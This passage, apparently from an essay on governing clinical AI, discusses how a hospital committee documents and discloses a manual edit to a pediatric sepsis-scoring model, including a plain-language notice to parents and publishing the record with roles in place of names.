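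Parents don't need the whole table, but a plain-language notice could tell them that the hospital uses a model to help spot sepsis and has raised the scores of children with very low blood-pressure readings, and whom to contact about it. The committee should also publish the full record with roles in place of the authors' names if it fears that staff would otherwise avoid making edits.

Filling in the record could change the edit before it affects any child. A committee that read the entry for the type of judgement might apply the higher score only after a second measurement confirmed the first.
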